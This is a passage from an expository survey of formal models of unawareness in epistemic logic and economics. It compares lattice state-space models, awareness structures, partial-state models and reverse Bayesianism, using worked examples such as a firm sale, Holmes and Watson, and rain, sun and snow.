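| The 1994 definition of awareness | A(E) = K(E) ∪ K¬K(E) |
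| Strong plausibility | U(E) is the intersection of ¬K(E), ¬K¬K(E), ¬K¬K¬K(E) and so on |
| KU introspection | KU(E) is the contradiction of S(E) |
| AU reflection | U(E) = UU(E) |
| Awareness of other minds | A₁(E) = A₁A₂(E) = A₁K₂(E) |

Symmetry, the conjunction property and the rest of Schipper's list hold as well.

The table includes all four conditions of the impossibility theorem, yet unawareness is not trivial, for much the same reason as in Li's model. The proof shows only that an agent who is unaware of E does not know S(E)↑, which does not contradict necessitation because necessitation concerns Ω.

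This depends on the definition of events. Heifetz and colleagues consider combining all the states into a single space while keeping the possibility sets. At s₁ the owner would then consider "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" possible but not s₁, so he would be deluded, certain that the true state was not the case. The impossibility theorem would also apply, since the model would have a single space.

The last property in the table is the strong assumption that anyone who can think of the lawsuit can also think of any other person in the model knowing about it or being aware of it. The model therefore cannot represent an owner who has thought of the lawsuit but not of the buyer's view of it. The property also implies that whenever everyone is aware of an event, there is common awareness of it, meaning that everyone is aware that everyone is aware of it, and so on. This result is weaker than it sounds,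 because two parties who have both thought of the lawsuit can each conceive of the other having done so without knowing that the other has.

Unawareness does not come from weak reasoning in this model. Board, Chung and Schipper (2011, as summarized by Schipper) dropped the conditions of generalized reflexivity and stationarity. Without these conditions, truth and introspection can fail, as one would expect, but so can KU introspection. A person who reasons less well may then "know" that she is unaware of a particular event.

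### The owner's model and the buyer's model

At every full state, the owner's possibility set lies in the lawsuit space, so his model consists of that space and everything below it, which is just the bare space. The buyer's model consists of the innovation space and the bare space. At both states the owner has in mind, the buyer considers only "status quo" possible, so the model he attributes to her is the bare space alone. She attributes the same model to him.

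The owner is right that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit, but he cannot conceive of the innovation she has thought of. As far as he can tell, she values the firm at exactly $100 a share, and she has the same impression of him, so neither finds it odd that the other would trade at that price. Neither knows anything false. The event that the buyer is aware of the innovation can be expressed only in a state space that includes the innovation, so the owner, who is unaware of that space, has no opinion about the event.

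One could thus show the owner his part of the model without telling him anything new. But in Fagin and Halpern's sentence-based model, a buyer who saw the whole structure would learn of the lawsuit. Belardinelli and Schipper likewise regard that model as an outside modeller's description and the lattice as open to a subjective reading. The difference matters in game theory, where players have to analyse the situation themselves.

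A state in the lattice can describe what an agent is aware of as well as the answers to questions about the firm. Suppose the owner is unsure whether the buyer has thought of the lawsuit. The lawsuit space then needs four states, because each of its two original states splits into one where the buyer is aware of the lawsuit and one where she isn't. Where she is aware of it, her possibility set lies in the lawsuit space, and where she isn't, it lies in the bare space. Heifetz and colleagues criticized an early version of Li's model because a person who was certain of the answers to all the questions she had in mind would also have to know which of those questions everyone else had in mind.

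Their example has two facts and one person. For each fact, she may know whether it holds, be aware of it without knowing whether it holds, or be unaware of it. This makes nine combinations, and each can occur with any of the four ways the two facts can be true or false, so the richest space has 36 states. The space for a single fact has six states, and in two of them she is unaware of that fact. She never considers those two states possible, and Modica and Rustichini's single-agent model leaves them out. But a second person who is aware of the fact needs them to conceive of her as unaware of it.

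### Building the spaces from a language

The definitions so far do not involve language. The spaces are sets, the projections are functions, and "expressive" is only a suggestive name for the order between spaces. It is also unclear whether the model covers every situation it should. *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005; final version 2008) addresses both issues by constructing the lattice from sentences.

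The language has a set X of elementary sentences, such as "there is a lawsuit", the connectives "not" and "and", and for each person i the phrase "i knows that". Awareness is an abbreviation, following the 1994 definition. Each subset α of X has a sub-language containing only the sentences built from elementary sentences in α.

A state in the space for α is a maximally consistent set of sentences from that sub-language. It contains no contradiction, and for every sentence of the sub-language it contains either that sentence or its negation. A state is therefore a complete description, in a limited vocabulary, of the facts and of everyone's knowledge and awareness. Larger vocabularies give more expressive spaces. Projecting a state to a less expressive space removes every sentence that uses a word missing from that space's vocabulary.

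The possibility sets come from the descriptions as well. At a state ω, person i considers ω′ possible if two requirements hold:

- every sentence that i knows according to ω is in ω′;
- for each sentence, ω′ contains it or its negation exactly when i is aware of it according to ω.

The first requirement is the standard one for knowledge. The second is that ω′ lies in the space whose vocabulary covers exactly what i is aware of.

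Consistency depends on the rules of proof. The axioms require that what a person knows is true, that if she knows something, she knows that she knows it, and that awareness has the symmetry and conjunction properties. A person is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of anyone's knowing it. Under the rule for drawing conclusions, a person who knows some sentences also knows any sentence they together imply, provided that every elementary sentence in the conclusion appears in them. Li's model has the same restriction.

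Heifetz and colleagues proved that these spaces, projections and possibility sets satisfy all the conditions of the lattice model. They also proved that the sentences and the set-based operators agree. For example, the states that contain "i knows that there is a lawsuit" are exactly the states in K(L) for person i. Every consistent description of what people know and are aware of is true at some state of the construction. A sentence is provable from the axioms exactly when it is true at every state where it is defined, in every lattice model.

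The words "where it is defined" are necessary because a state without the word "lawsuit" contains neither "there is a lawsuit" nor its negation. Giving that sentence a truth value in such a state would require a third value besides true and false. Halpern and Rêgo developed a three-valued logic for the same models in parallel work.

The construction justifies describing some spaces as more expressive than others, since it shows that the order of spaces can always be read as an order of vocabularies. The 2004 draft also suggests other readings, in which poorer spaces could represent coarse perception or the cruder descriptions people settle for when they run out of time or computing power, but it develops neither idea formally. The construction is impractical for applications. With two people, even a single elementary sentence gives infinitely many states, because a description must include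 what each knows about the other's knowledge, and so on without end. For applications such as the firm, economists write down a small lattice by hand.

### When unawareness also distorts one's view of others

In *Unawareness of Theorems*, Galanis (2011) argues that the model credits unaware people with too much knowledge. Someone who is unaware of a dimension may miss a connection between facts that would answer a question she has in mind. She may also underestimate what other people know.

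His example is a variant of the stolen horse. Watson wonders whether there was an intruder in the stable but has not thought about the dog. (In Li's version, Watson knew about the dog and had not thought of an intruder.) Holmes is aware of both the intruder question and the dog, and he knows the theorem "no barking implies no intruder". The theorem rules out an intruder with a silent dog, so the richer space has only three states. If the dog barked, Holmes can't tell whether there was an intruder, and if it did not, he knows there was none. Watson never knows whether there was an intruder, and is certain that Holmes doesn't know either.

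| State | Holmes considers possible | Watson considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Barking, intruder | both barking states | intruder, no intruder |
| Barking, no intruder | both barking states | intruder, no intruder |
| No barking, no intruder | that state alone | intruder, no intruder |
| Intruder | intruder, no intruder | intruder, no intruder |
| No intruder | intruder, no intruder | intruder, no intruder |

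This violates the condition that projections preserve knowledge. Two of the richer states, one with barking and one without, project to "no intruder". Applied to the state without barking, the condition implies that Holmes considers only "no intruder" possible when the state is "no intruder". Applied to the state with barking, it implies that he considers both "intruder" and "no intruder" possible. These implications contradict each other, so Galanis drops the condition.

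Without it, the set of states where a person knows an event may no longer be an event, and statements about what one person knows of another's knowledge lose their meaning. Galanis therefore redefines events as subsets of a single space and gives each person a separate knowledge operator for each space. In the richer space, Holmes knows that there was no intruder when the dog is silent. In Watson's space, he never does. The relation between the operators is a property called Awareness Leads to Knowledge:

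if S′ ≽ S, then K in S(E) ⊆ (K in S′(E))↓S ∩ A in S(E),

where "K in S" and "A in S" are the operators that describe the person's knowledge and awareness in the vocabulary of S. A richer vocabulary never credits a person with less knowledge of E than a poorer one, and it may credit her with more. When projections preserve knowledge, the two sides are equal.

In this model, Watson may think Holmes is ignorant of something that Holmes knows, but he never credits Holmes with knowledge that Holmes lacks. Two people can also disagree about what a third knows. Suppose it is raining and a man sits in a basement without windows. One observer knows that the basement has a computer connected to a camera outdoors and that the man is aware of it, so she knows that he knows it is raining. Another observer has never thought of such a computer and is certain that the man does not know it is raining. This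 disagreement cannot occur in the original lattice model, because both observers' claims would have to be true.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how certain Watson should be. The original lattice can also represent the story if we split Watson's state "no intruder" into one where Holmes knows that there was no intruder and one where he does not. All five conditions then hold. But when the dog is silent, generalized reflexivity requires Watson to consider it possible that Holmes knows, so Watson is unsure whether Holmes knows and makes no mistake. Galanis admits that Watson's certainty rests on a false belief. Watson may believe that he has thought of everything, that Holmes is unaware of whatever Watson is unaware of, or that anything else Holmes is aware of does not help answer the question. Given what Watson knows of Holmes, he would be unlikely to believe any of these, though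 many people who lack a concept probably do underestimate those who have it.

The difference matters for trade. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, the updated probabilities are equal. No-trade theorems use similar reasoning to show that differences in information alone give rational people no reason to bet against each other. Galanis shows that Aumann's result holds for probabilities defined on the common state space, the richest space that everyone is commonly known to be aware of, but fails for the probabilities on which a more aware person acts.

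Suppose the common starting probabilities are 1/2 for barking with an intruder and 1/4 for each of the other two states. In Watson's space, which is also the common one, "intruder" and "no intruder" then have probability 1/2 each, and it is common knowledge there that both men put the chance of no intruder at 1/2. If the dog did not bark, however, Holmes actually puts that chance at 1 and will bet at even odds that there was no intruder. If the dog did bark, he puts it at 1/3 and will take the other side. Watson sees no reason to refuse either bet, because he believes Holmes is as ignorant as he is.

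In the standard model, such a gap would close. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, if there are finitely many states, two people who take turns announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear will eventually agree. The process requires each to know how the other's information depends on the state, and Watson is wrong about how Holmes's does. In the version with the split state, Watson is right about this, so he would take Holmes's eagerness to bet that there was no intruder as evidence that Holmes knew something, and would refuse the bet. Galanis's result on trade therefore depends on Watson's certainty that Holmes is ignorant, and not only on the dog's absence from Watson's space.

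Galanis's model drops one of the lattice model's conditions. He compared the axioms of the two models and found that his is neither a generalization nor a weakening of the lattice model, because changing the knowledge operators also changes what the sentences mean.

### Other ways to write the same structure

Later work has sought other foundations for the lattice or more economical ways to write it. In *Awareness Logic*, Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2021) praise the lattice as elegant and intuitive but object that it does not explicitly distinguish uncertainty from unawareness. A single possibility set represents both, since the space it lies in determines awareness and the states it contains determine knowledge. They instead build a lattice of Kripke models, which are the standard structure in logic. Each model has a set of states and, for each agent, a relation that links each state to those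 the agent considers possible there. A formal language generates this lattice from the outset, whereas the 2006 model is connected to language only through the later canonical construction.

In 2024 Fukuda axiomatized the model by starting from operators for "knowing whether". A person knows whether E holds if she knows E or knows its negation, so J(E) = K(E) ∪ K(¬E). The other operators in the lattice model can be recovered from J. Since a person can know only what is true, K(E) is the intersection of E and J(E). Awareness of E is J(K(E)), because a person is aware of an event exactly when she knows whether she knows it. J suits the idea of a missing question because it treats an event and its negation alike.

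Rathke (2025), in *A representation theorem for events within lattice structures of state-spaces*, simplifies the collection of events by keeping only one description of each fact, the one that requires the least expressive space. For example, "there is a lawsuit" is kept and "there is a lawsuit, with or without an innovation" is dropped. Rathke orders the remaining events by which full states they contain. In the firm example, this leaves 16 events, one for each subset of the four full states. Rathke reports that rational agents can recover the whole lattice of events from the reduced collection, and that the two structures are isomorphic under mild conditions. The definition of awareness depends on having separate tautologies about lawsuits and innovations. The reduced collection has only one event that always holds, so one must rebuild the lattice to get these tautologies back.

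Rathke also objects to giving each space its own empty event, because set theory allows only one empty set. That objection applies to events defined merely as sets, but Schipper defines them as pairs, and two pairs can share an empty first component and differ in the second. Rathke's own convention creates a worse problem by making the negation of "there will be a lawsuit or there will not" an event that holds at every state.

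## The case for keeping one set of states

The lattice needs nine states in four spaces for the firm example, while Fagin and Halpern's 1988 awareness structures need only the analyst's four states. Two more recent proposals also keep a single set of states, and both dispute the usual reading of the 1998 impossibility theorem.

### Lists of sentences

Fagin and Halpern started from Hector Levesque's logic of implicit and explicit belief and added one ingredient to the standard model. As Schipper sets it out, an awareness structure has a set of states and a truth value for every elementary sentence at every state. Each person has an accessibility relation, which links a state to the states she considers possible there. At each state she also has a list of the sentences she is aware of. For a sentence p at a state s:

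- she implicitly knows p if p is true at every state accessible from s;
- she is aware of p if p is on her list at s;
- she explicitly knows p if she implicitly knows it and is aware of it.

In the firm example, neither the owner nor the buyer can tell any of the four states apart, so all four are accessible from each. At every state, the owner's list contains all the sentences about the lawsuit and none that mention the innovation. The buyer's list contains the sentences about the innovation and none that mention the lawsuit.

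The sentence "the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit" is true at all four states, so the owner implicitly knows it. It mentions only the lawsuit, so it is on his list and he also knows it explicitly. "The owner is unaware of the innovation" is also true at all four states, so he implicitly knows it. But this sentence mentions the innovation, so it is not on his list and he does not know it explicitly.

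Fagin and Halpern allow any list of sentences, so a person can be aware of "p and q" without being aware of "q and p". Schipper suggests this could be useful for studying search engines, because people usually stop reading a page of results when they find a satisfactory one, and what they become aware of therefore depends on the order of the results. The lattice model does not allow awareness to depend on order in this way, because it treats a conjunction as an intersection of events, which is the same in either order. Fagin and Halpern also suggest listing only the sentences whose truth a person can work out within a given time. She may then explicitly know p, and explicitly know that p implies q, without explicitly knowing q. In the lattice model, anyone who knows p and knows that p implies q also knows q.

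Because an unrestricted list can record any pattern of awareness, it does not predict which one will occur, and the modeller has to supply the psychology separately. Schipper noted in 2014 that nobody had yet explored realistic applications such as the one to search results.

### Three senses of awareness

Lists of sentences avoid the 1998 theorem because they can separate sentences that are true at the same states. Fritz and Lederman argue that even this step is unnecessary for some kinds of awareness. They distinguish three things that people might mean by being aware of something:

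- attending to it;
- having the concepts needed to conceive of it;
- being able to process it, for example to work out whether a sentence is true.

In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory does not attend to the dog's silence until Holmes mentions it, but he has all the concepts he needs and understands Holmes at once. He might also fail to process a very long tautology about the dog, although he can conceive of everything in it. Fritz and Lederman think standard state spaces may be inadequate for modelling processing, which is a relation to sentences. They see no such obstacle to modelling attending and conceiving, which they take to be relations to events.

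They reply that the theorem's conditions need not hold at every state. Some states represent situations that the analyst wants to describe, and others are in the model only to specify what someone knows in those situations. For instance, an analyst who studies rational people who doubt each other's rationality must include states in which those people are irrational, without predicting that such states will occur. Dekel and colleagues impose their three conditions on unawareness at every state, but their arguments support the conditions only at states of the first kind.

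Fritz and Lederman give an example with four states and one agent, in which state 1 is the situation of interest. The agent is aware of an event if it is a union of the groups in the last column.

| State | States she considers possible | Groups that fix her awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

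Let E be the event {2}. At state 1 she is unaware of E, because E splits the group {2, 3, 4}. She is aware of E only at state 2, so U(E) is {1, 3, 4}. U(E) also splits that group, so at state 1 she is unaware of her own unawareness, as AU reflection requires. At state 1 she considers all four states possible, so she does not know E, does not know that she does not know it, and does not know that she is unaware of it. All three conditions therefore hold at state 1, and she knows the whole state space at every state.

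At states 3 and 4, however, she knows that she is unaware of E, which violates KU introspection. Fritz and Lederman argue that the conditions themselves require such states. If an agent is unaware of E, AU reflection and plausibility imply that she does not know that she does not know U(E). The usual way to represent this is to include a state, possible as far as she knows, at which she knows U(E).

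The argument is sound, but it affects how one reads the model. Someone who has never conceived of E does not picture a situation in which she knows that she has not conceived of it, so states 3 and 4 are not possibilities as she sees them. Fritz and Lederman do not claim otherwise. They interpret such states only through what the states imply about her knowledge and awareness at state 1.

### Must someone aware of a conjunction be aware of its parts?

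Fritz and Lederman also prove a triviality result of their own, whose conditions need to hold at only one state. It uses symmetry and half of the conjunction property, namely that someone aware of "E and F" is aware of E and of F. Suppose the buyer is aware of the innovation, N. The set N equals N ∩ S, where S is the set of all states, so she is aware of S. By symmetry, she is aware of the empty event, ∅. Since ∅ equals ∅ ∩ L, she is also aware of the lawsuit, L.

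They conclude that the conjunction property must be dropped, at least for attending and conceiving. Suppose Gregory is thinking about whether the dog barked and not about whether Holmes is smoking a pipe. "The dog barked" is true at the same states as "the dog barked, and if Holmes is smoking then the dog barked". If an event is only a set of states, these are the same event, and the conjunction property implies that Gregory is attending to a conditional about Holmes's pipe. The same problem arises for conceiving. A person without the concept of a black hole can conceive of the contradiction that there is and is not a sheep. This is the same event as the contradiction that there is and is not a black hole, so the conjunction property implies that the person can conceive of there being a black hole.

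A supporter of the lattice would accept the reasoning but draw the opposite conclusion, that an event must include more than a set of full states. Which side is right depends on whether one wants awareness to apply to truth conditions alone or to truth conditions expressed in particular concepts. Economists usually explain unawareness as a lack of concepts, which favours the second view.

Fritz and Lederman also have doubts about the 1998 conditions. The Plausibility condition implies that anyone who knows something is aware of it. This is false when awareness means attention, since people know that there are more than four stars even when they aren't thinking about the number of stars.

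A single state space makes decision theory straightforward. The analyst keeps one probability measure and marks the events the agent attends to, and the agent acts on the probabilities of those events. In one example with five equally likely states, a risky option pays 1, 5, 7, 5 and 1, and a safe option always pays 4. Bob has no information and expects 3.8 from the risky option, so he prefers the safe one. Alice knows the state when it is one of the middle three, where the risky option pays at least 5. In state 1 she considers the first three states possible, and in state 5 she considers the last three possible. She expects about 4.33 from the risky option in both cases. She therefore always prefers the risky option, and she and Bob can trade.

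But this trade depends on a mistake in Alice's reasoning. At state 1 she considers state 2 possible, although at state 2 she would know she was there. Fritz and Lederman note that no-trade theorems generally fail without partitions, and that plausibility is incompatible with partitions in models of this kind. Their example shows that the 1998 conditions allow speculative trade, but it does not separate the effect of unawareness from that of faulty inference. Awareness structures can separate the two, because the accessibility relation can form a partition while the lists leave sentences out.

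### Partial states

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, keeps one set of states but lets some of them leave matters open. He starts by objecting to the 1994 definition, by which a person is aware of something if she knows it or knows that she does not know it. An overconfident investor believes that he knows a firm to be profitable, when in fact it is hiding losses by fraud. He does not know that it is profitable, because it isn't. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he believes he has it. By the 1994 definition he is therefore unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it.

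The objection defeats the definition as a general account of awareness. It matters less for models in which information forms a partition, because nobody in those models is overconfident. Schipper defends partitions as a benchmark of rationality, not as a description of how people reason.

Holliday orders states by refinement, where one state refines another if it settles everything the other settles and perhaps more. An event E is a set of states that includes every refinement of its members. In addition, any state outside E must have a refinement that settles that E does not occur. The negation of E is the set of states that have no refinement in E, so a partial state can lie outside both E and its negation.

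Each state also has a set of states that the agent is aware of. She is aware of E at a state ω if, at ω and at all its refinements, whenever she is aware of a state ν, she is also aware of the coarsest refinements of ν in E and those in the negation of E. Informally, she can divide any situation she has in mind according to whether E holds.

Holliday applies this to a version of the Watson story in which Watson thinks about barking only if he hears a bark. The three states are "bark", "no bark" and "open", which the first two refine. Watson is aware of all three states at "bark", but only of "open" at the other two. At "no bark" he cannot divide "open" into its two refinements, so he is unaware of the event that the dog barks. For the same reason, he is unaware of his own unawareness.

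To escape the impossibility theorem, Holliday weakens plausibility. An agent who is unaware of E still does not know E. She also does not know that she does not know E, unless "she does not know E" is the trivial event that holds at every state:

if ¬K(E) ≠ S, then U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(E).

The 1998 proof needs to exclude this exception because the proof applies plausibility to the event U(E), which the agent never knows. Watson is unaware of the barking only at "no bark", and his unawareness there prevents him from knowing that he is unaware of it. "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking" therefore holds at all three states, which makes it the trivial event, and everyone knows the trivial event. Holliday says this seems odd only if we confuse the event with the sentence that describes it. Watson may know the event under the description "it is raining or it is not", which requires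 no thought of dogs.

The defence is consistent, but it has an awkward result in the firm example. The nine states of the lattice can serve as Holliday's states if the owner is aware only of the two lawsuit states and the bare one. He is then aware of the lawsuit and unaware of the innovation, as the example requires. But he is unaware of the innovation at every state, so his unawareness is the trivial event, and he knows it. KU introspection and AU reflection therefore both fail. To restore them, the modeller has to add states at which the owner has thought of the innovation, though the example contains no such states.

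Awareness in this model cannot be defined in terms of knowledge or belief. Holliday proves this with two variants of the Watson example. In both, Watson learns nothing at any state, and he knows and believes only the trivial event. But he is aware of all three states in one variant and only of "open" in the other, so he is aware of the barking in only the first. The owner's single-block partition had the same defect. Holliday records awareness separately to fix this, whereas the lattice model changes what counts as an event.

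Because of that change, the lattice model loses some ordinary laws of logic. For example, "E, and either E or F" should be the same event as E, but in the lattice model it may not be, because F can bring in a new question. Holliday suggests that each event in the lattice is really a pair of a truth condition and a subject matter, which some philosophers call a directed proposition. In his own model, events form a Boolean algebra, the structure usually used in probability theory. The firm example has 16 such events, one for each set of full states.

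He also proves that every Boolean algebra of events with operators for awareness, knowledge and belief has a partial-state model that represents it exactly, provided that two conditions hold. The agent must be aware of the trivial event, of the negation of any event she is aware of and of the conjunction of any two events she is aware of, and knowledge and belief must satisfy some minimal axioms. For example, a partial-state model can represent an agent who can conceive of every finite sequence of coin tosses but of no infinite one, while Fritz and Lederman's models cannot. The theorem does not cover lattice models, because their events do not form a Boolean algebra.

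### When lists and lattices are equivalent

Lists of sentences and lattices of spaces turn out to be closely related once two restrictions are placed on the lists:

- a person is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every elementary sentence in it;
- her list is the same at every state she considers possible.

Schipper calls awareness of this kind "propositionally determined". The first restriction reduces each list to a set of elementary sentences, or equivalently a set of questions, and excludes the search-engine case.

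Halpern proved in 2001 that the 1994 definition of awareness holds in every awareness structure that meets this first restriction and has partitional information. Modica and Rustichini's single-agent model is equivalent to structures of this kind. In 2012, Sander Heinsalu proved a similar equivalence for Li's single-agent model. The main result for several agents is Halpern and Leandro Rêgo's 2008 proof that partitional, propositionally determined awareness structures are equivalent to the lattice models of Heifetz and colleagues.

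Equivalence here means that every model of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind in which the same sentences about facts, explicit knowledge and awareness are true. Belardinelli and Rendsvig prove the 2008 result again with explicit conversions that go through a third kind of model. To convert an awareness structure into a lattice, one makes a copy of the states for each set of elementary sentences and deletes from that copy the elementary sentences outside the set. A person's possibility set consists of the accessible states, described in the vocabulary shared by her current state and her list.

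In the other direction, one keeps only the richest space. A state t is accessible from s if t projects into the possibility set at s. The list at s contains every sentence that can be expressed in that set's space. At s₁, for example, the owner's possibility set is {lawsuit, no lawsuit}. All four full states project into it, so all four are accessible, and his list contains the sentences about the lawsuit. The result is the awareness structure described earlier.

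Within these restrictions, the lattice and lists can represent the same patterns of explicit knowledge and awareness, so expressive power is no reason to prefer either. They also share a logic, so a complete set of axioms for one is complete for the other. The theorems do not apply to unrestricted lists, or to the models of Fritz and Lederman and of Holliday, which reject the conjunction property. They also concern only what is true in a model, not who can use it or how easily, and they leave out implicit knowledge.

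### Implicit knowledge and the agent's own view

Suppose the owner has seen laboratory results from which he could tell whether there will be an innovation, if he thought to ask. In an awareness structure, his accessibility relation now divides the states into {s₁, s₃} and {s₂, s₄}, while his list stays the same. He now implicitly knows whether there will be an innovation, but his explicit knowledge has not changed. The lattice model cannot represent what he has seen, because his possibility set is {lawsuit, no lawsuit} with or without the results.

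Halpern and Rêgo objected that the lattice lacks an outside perspective, and Belardinelli and Rendsvig make the same point. Both pairs argue that unless an agent is aware of everything, her possibility set does not lie in the richest space, so the model does not determine her uncertainty about full descriptions of the world. Heifetz and colleagues replied that an awareness structure offers only an outside perspective, because one needs the full model to work out what an agent knows.

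According to Belardinelli and Rendsvig, Halpern and Rêgo saw this as a difference in philosophical interpretation, but it also has practical consequences. To predict what the owner will know after someone mentions the innovation, an analyst needs a record of his implicit information. A player reasoning about an opponent needs a model she can hold in her own mind, and neither need is a reason to reject the other.

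Belardinelli and Rendsvig try to satisfy both with their lattice of Kripke models, which consists of an ordinary model and a copy of it for every poorer vocabulary. Each agent has an awareness map that sends each state to the same state in one of the copies. The map represents unawareness, and the accessibility relation represents only uncertainty.

They place three conditions on the map:

- it never leads to a richer vocabulary;
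- in the copy to which it leads, the agent knows what she is aware of;
- if a description of the world loses some sentences, her awareness loses those sentences and no others.

The copy with the full vocabulary provides the outside view, including implicit knowledge, and the copy the map leads to provides the agent's own view. These Kripke lattices satisfy the same sentences as propositionally determined awareness structures, even when the language includes implicit knowledge. This result holds even if the information does not form partitions. Kripke lattices use more states than the original lattice because distinct states never merge. The firm example needs four copies of four states, and the four states in the copy with an empty vocabulary do not differ in any way.

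In 2021, Belardinelli and Rendsvig left open whether the lattice of Heifetz and colleagues could represent implicit knowledge. Belardinelli and Schipper later defined implicit knowledge for that lattice consistently with its existing notion of explicit knowledge. They also introduced a variant that takes implicit knowledge and awareness as basic and derives explicit knowledge from them, as Fagin and Halpern had done. These additions extend the equivalence between lattices and awareness structures to implicit knowledge.

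They also improved awareness structures by linking each one to smaller structures with poorer vocabularies, which can serve as the agents' own views. An agent can then reason with an awareness structure that contains no sentences she has never thought of. But her structure is one of a family ordered by vocabulary, so the single set of states is enough only for the analyst.

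## Unawareness as missing states, and how that differs from a missing dimension

The man who wonders whether someone has broken in, but never thinks of a dog, is missing a state. When the dog occurs to him, he adds that state to his list.

In the usual Bayesian account of learning, such a list can only shrink, because new information rules states out and never adds any. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) set out to model a list that can grow. The *American Economic Review* published their paper in 2013.

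### States built from acts and consequences

Most decision models take the state space as given. Karni and Vierø instead build it from two finite sets, the acts F that the agent can choose and the consequences C that an act can have. A state is a function from F to C. It assigns one consequence to every act, so knowing the state means knowing what each act would lead to. The set of all these functions, written Cᶠ, is the conceivable state space. With m acts and n consequences, it has nᵐ states. The method comes from Schmeidler and Wakker (1987) and Karni and Schmeidler (1991).

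Suppose a patient can take drug A or drug B, and he has thought of two consequences: the drug cures him, or his condition does not change. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If he then hears of drug C, each state splits in two according to what drug C would do, which gives 2³ = 8 states.

| Old state | Drug A | Drug B | New states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cure | cure | 1 with C a cure; 1 with C no change |
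| 2 | no change | cure | 2 with C a cure; 2 with C no change |
| 3 | cure | no change | 3 with C a cure; 3 with C no change |
| 4 | no change | no change | 4 with C a cure; 4 with C no change |

Now suppose that he never hears of drug C but learns that a drug could make him worse. Two acts and three consequences give 3² = 9 states. The four old states remain unchanged, and the five new ones are those in which at least one of the drugs makes him worse.

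| | B cures | B changes nothing | B makes him worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cures** | old | old | new |
| **A changes nothing** | old | old | new |
| **A makes him worse** | new | new | new |

Drug C adds a dimension. Every state gets a third entry, and deleting that entry gives back the old state. Karni and Vierø define a projection that deletes the entry, and they note that Heifetz and colleagues use similar projections. Each old state is now an event containing two states. This kind of growth is called refinement.

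The new consequence adds new states to the old ones, which is called expansion, but every state still has two entries. Deleting entries from the new state "A makes him worse and B cures him" cannot produce any of the four states he started with.

Some discoveries add new ways to reach familiar consequences, while others add new consequences. When traders invented options, they found new ways to make and lose money, and Fermi's artificial chain reaction of 1942 was a new way to produce electricity and explosions. All of these consequences were already familiar. Columbus, however, could plan for shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but he could not have listed finding a new continent as a possible consequence.

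Karni and Vierø also discuss discoveries that connect a known act to a known consequence. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, so their conceivable state space already includes states in which the bowls lead to fever. In the model, they have thought of this and dismissed it as impossible. They had probably never thought of it, but the construction cannot represent that, because in it anyone who has thought of an act and a consequence has also thought of the act leading to the consequence.

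### Rain, sun and snow

A simple example shows when we can redescribe a missing state as a missing dimension. Suppose the weather can be rain, sun or snow, and someone has never thought of snow.

If her two states are "rain" and "not rain", then "not rain" includes snow. Rain projects to "rain", and sun and snow both project to "not rain", so each of the three full states has exactly one counterpart in her space. When she hears of snow, "not rain" splits into "sun" and "snow". Her awareness has grown by refinement, and the lattice of state spaces can represent it both before and after the change.

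If her two states are "rain" and "sun", snow has no counterpart. Heifetz and colleagues require projections to be defined on every state of the richer space, and a projection is supposed to only erase detail. Erasing detail from a description of a snowy day never produces a description of a sunny one, so no such projection exists.

A function could still send snow to "sun", but the event "it is sunny" would then hold while it was snowing, because an event in the lattice includes every fuller version of its states. Her state "sun" would now mean "not rain". If the function sent snow to "rain" instead, "rain" would mean "not sun". Her two states give no reason to prefer either reading, so the analyst has to choose.

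The same difficulty affects Karni and Vierø's remark that one can form a state space for every subset of the acts and every subset of the consequences, and that these spaces form a complete lattice when ordered by inclusion. They are right about the order, but the lattice model also needs projections, and leaving out a consequence does not provide one as leaving out an act does.

A more promising way to recast the missing state is to break the weather into three yes-or-no questions, namely whether it is raining, whether it is sunny and whether it is snowing. Someone who lacks the third question has a space with four combinations of answers to the other two. A snowy day now projects to "no rain and no sun". This projection exists only if she has that combination in mind, and a person who lists only "rain" and "sun" as possible states has ruled it out as a contradiction.

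Li's *Modeling Unawareness in Arbitrary State Spaces* makes this observation in a footnote, with an equivalent example. A missing state thus amounts to a missing dimension plus the mistaken belief that one of the remaining combinations of answers cannot occur.

### Being wrong as well as vague

Unlike a missing dimension, a missing state can make a person certain of something false. Charlie's states leave his hearing unspecified, but one of them is always true. Someone who lists only "rain" and "sun" as possible states is certain on a snowy day that it is either raining or sunny.

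Romeo makes a mistake of this kind when he finds Juliet lifeless. He has not thought of a potion that imitates death, so he is certain that she is dead. If he had thought of such a potion but considered it unlikely, he would have had to weigh it against death when he saw her. Ewerhart (2001), in *An Example for a Game Involving Unawareness*, uses the story to argue that unawareness is not strategically equivalent to uncertainty. When players revise their probabilities during a game, they may end up with different ones depending on whether they were unaware of a possibility or uncertain about it.

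When a state is missing, a person can also conceive of an event without being able to conceive of its complement. For the analyst, "rain or sun" is the complement of "snow". Someone who has never thought of snow can still think of "rain or sun", but to her it is a truism and doesn't involve any thought of snow.

Ewerhart (2001), in *Heterogeneous Awareness and the Possibility of Agreement*, builds a general model in which unawareness is an incomplete list of states. There is one set of states, and at each state the agent is aware of a subset of them, which can be any subset. As Schipper explains, the agent may be aware of an event but unaware of its complement, so symmetry fails.

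In the weather example, suppose that the agent is always aware of rain and sun only, and count her as aware of an event when she has every state in it in mind. She is then aware of "rain" but not of its complement, "sun or snow", and aware of "sun" but not of "rain or snow". She is never aware of both an event and its complement, because together they contain all the states, including snow.

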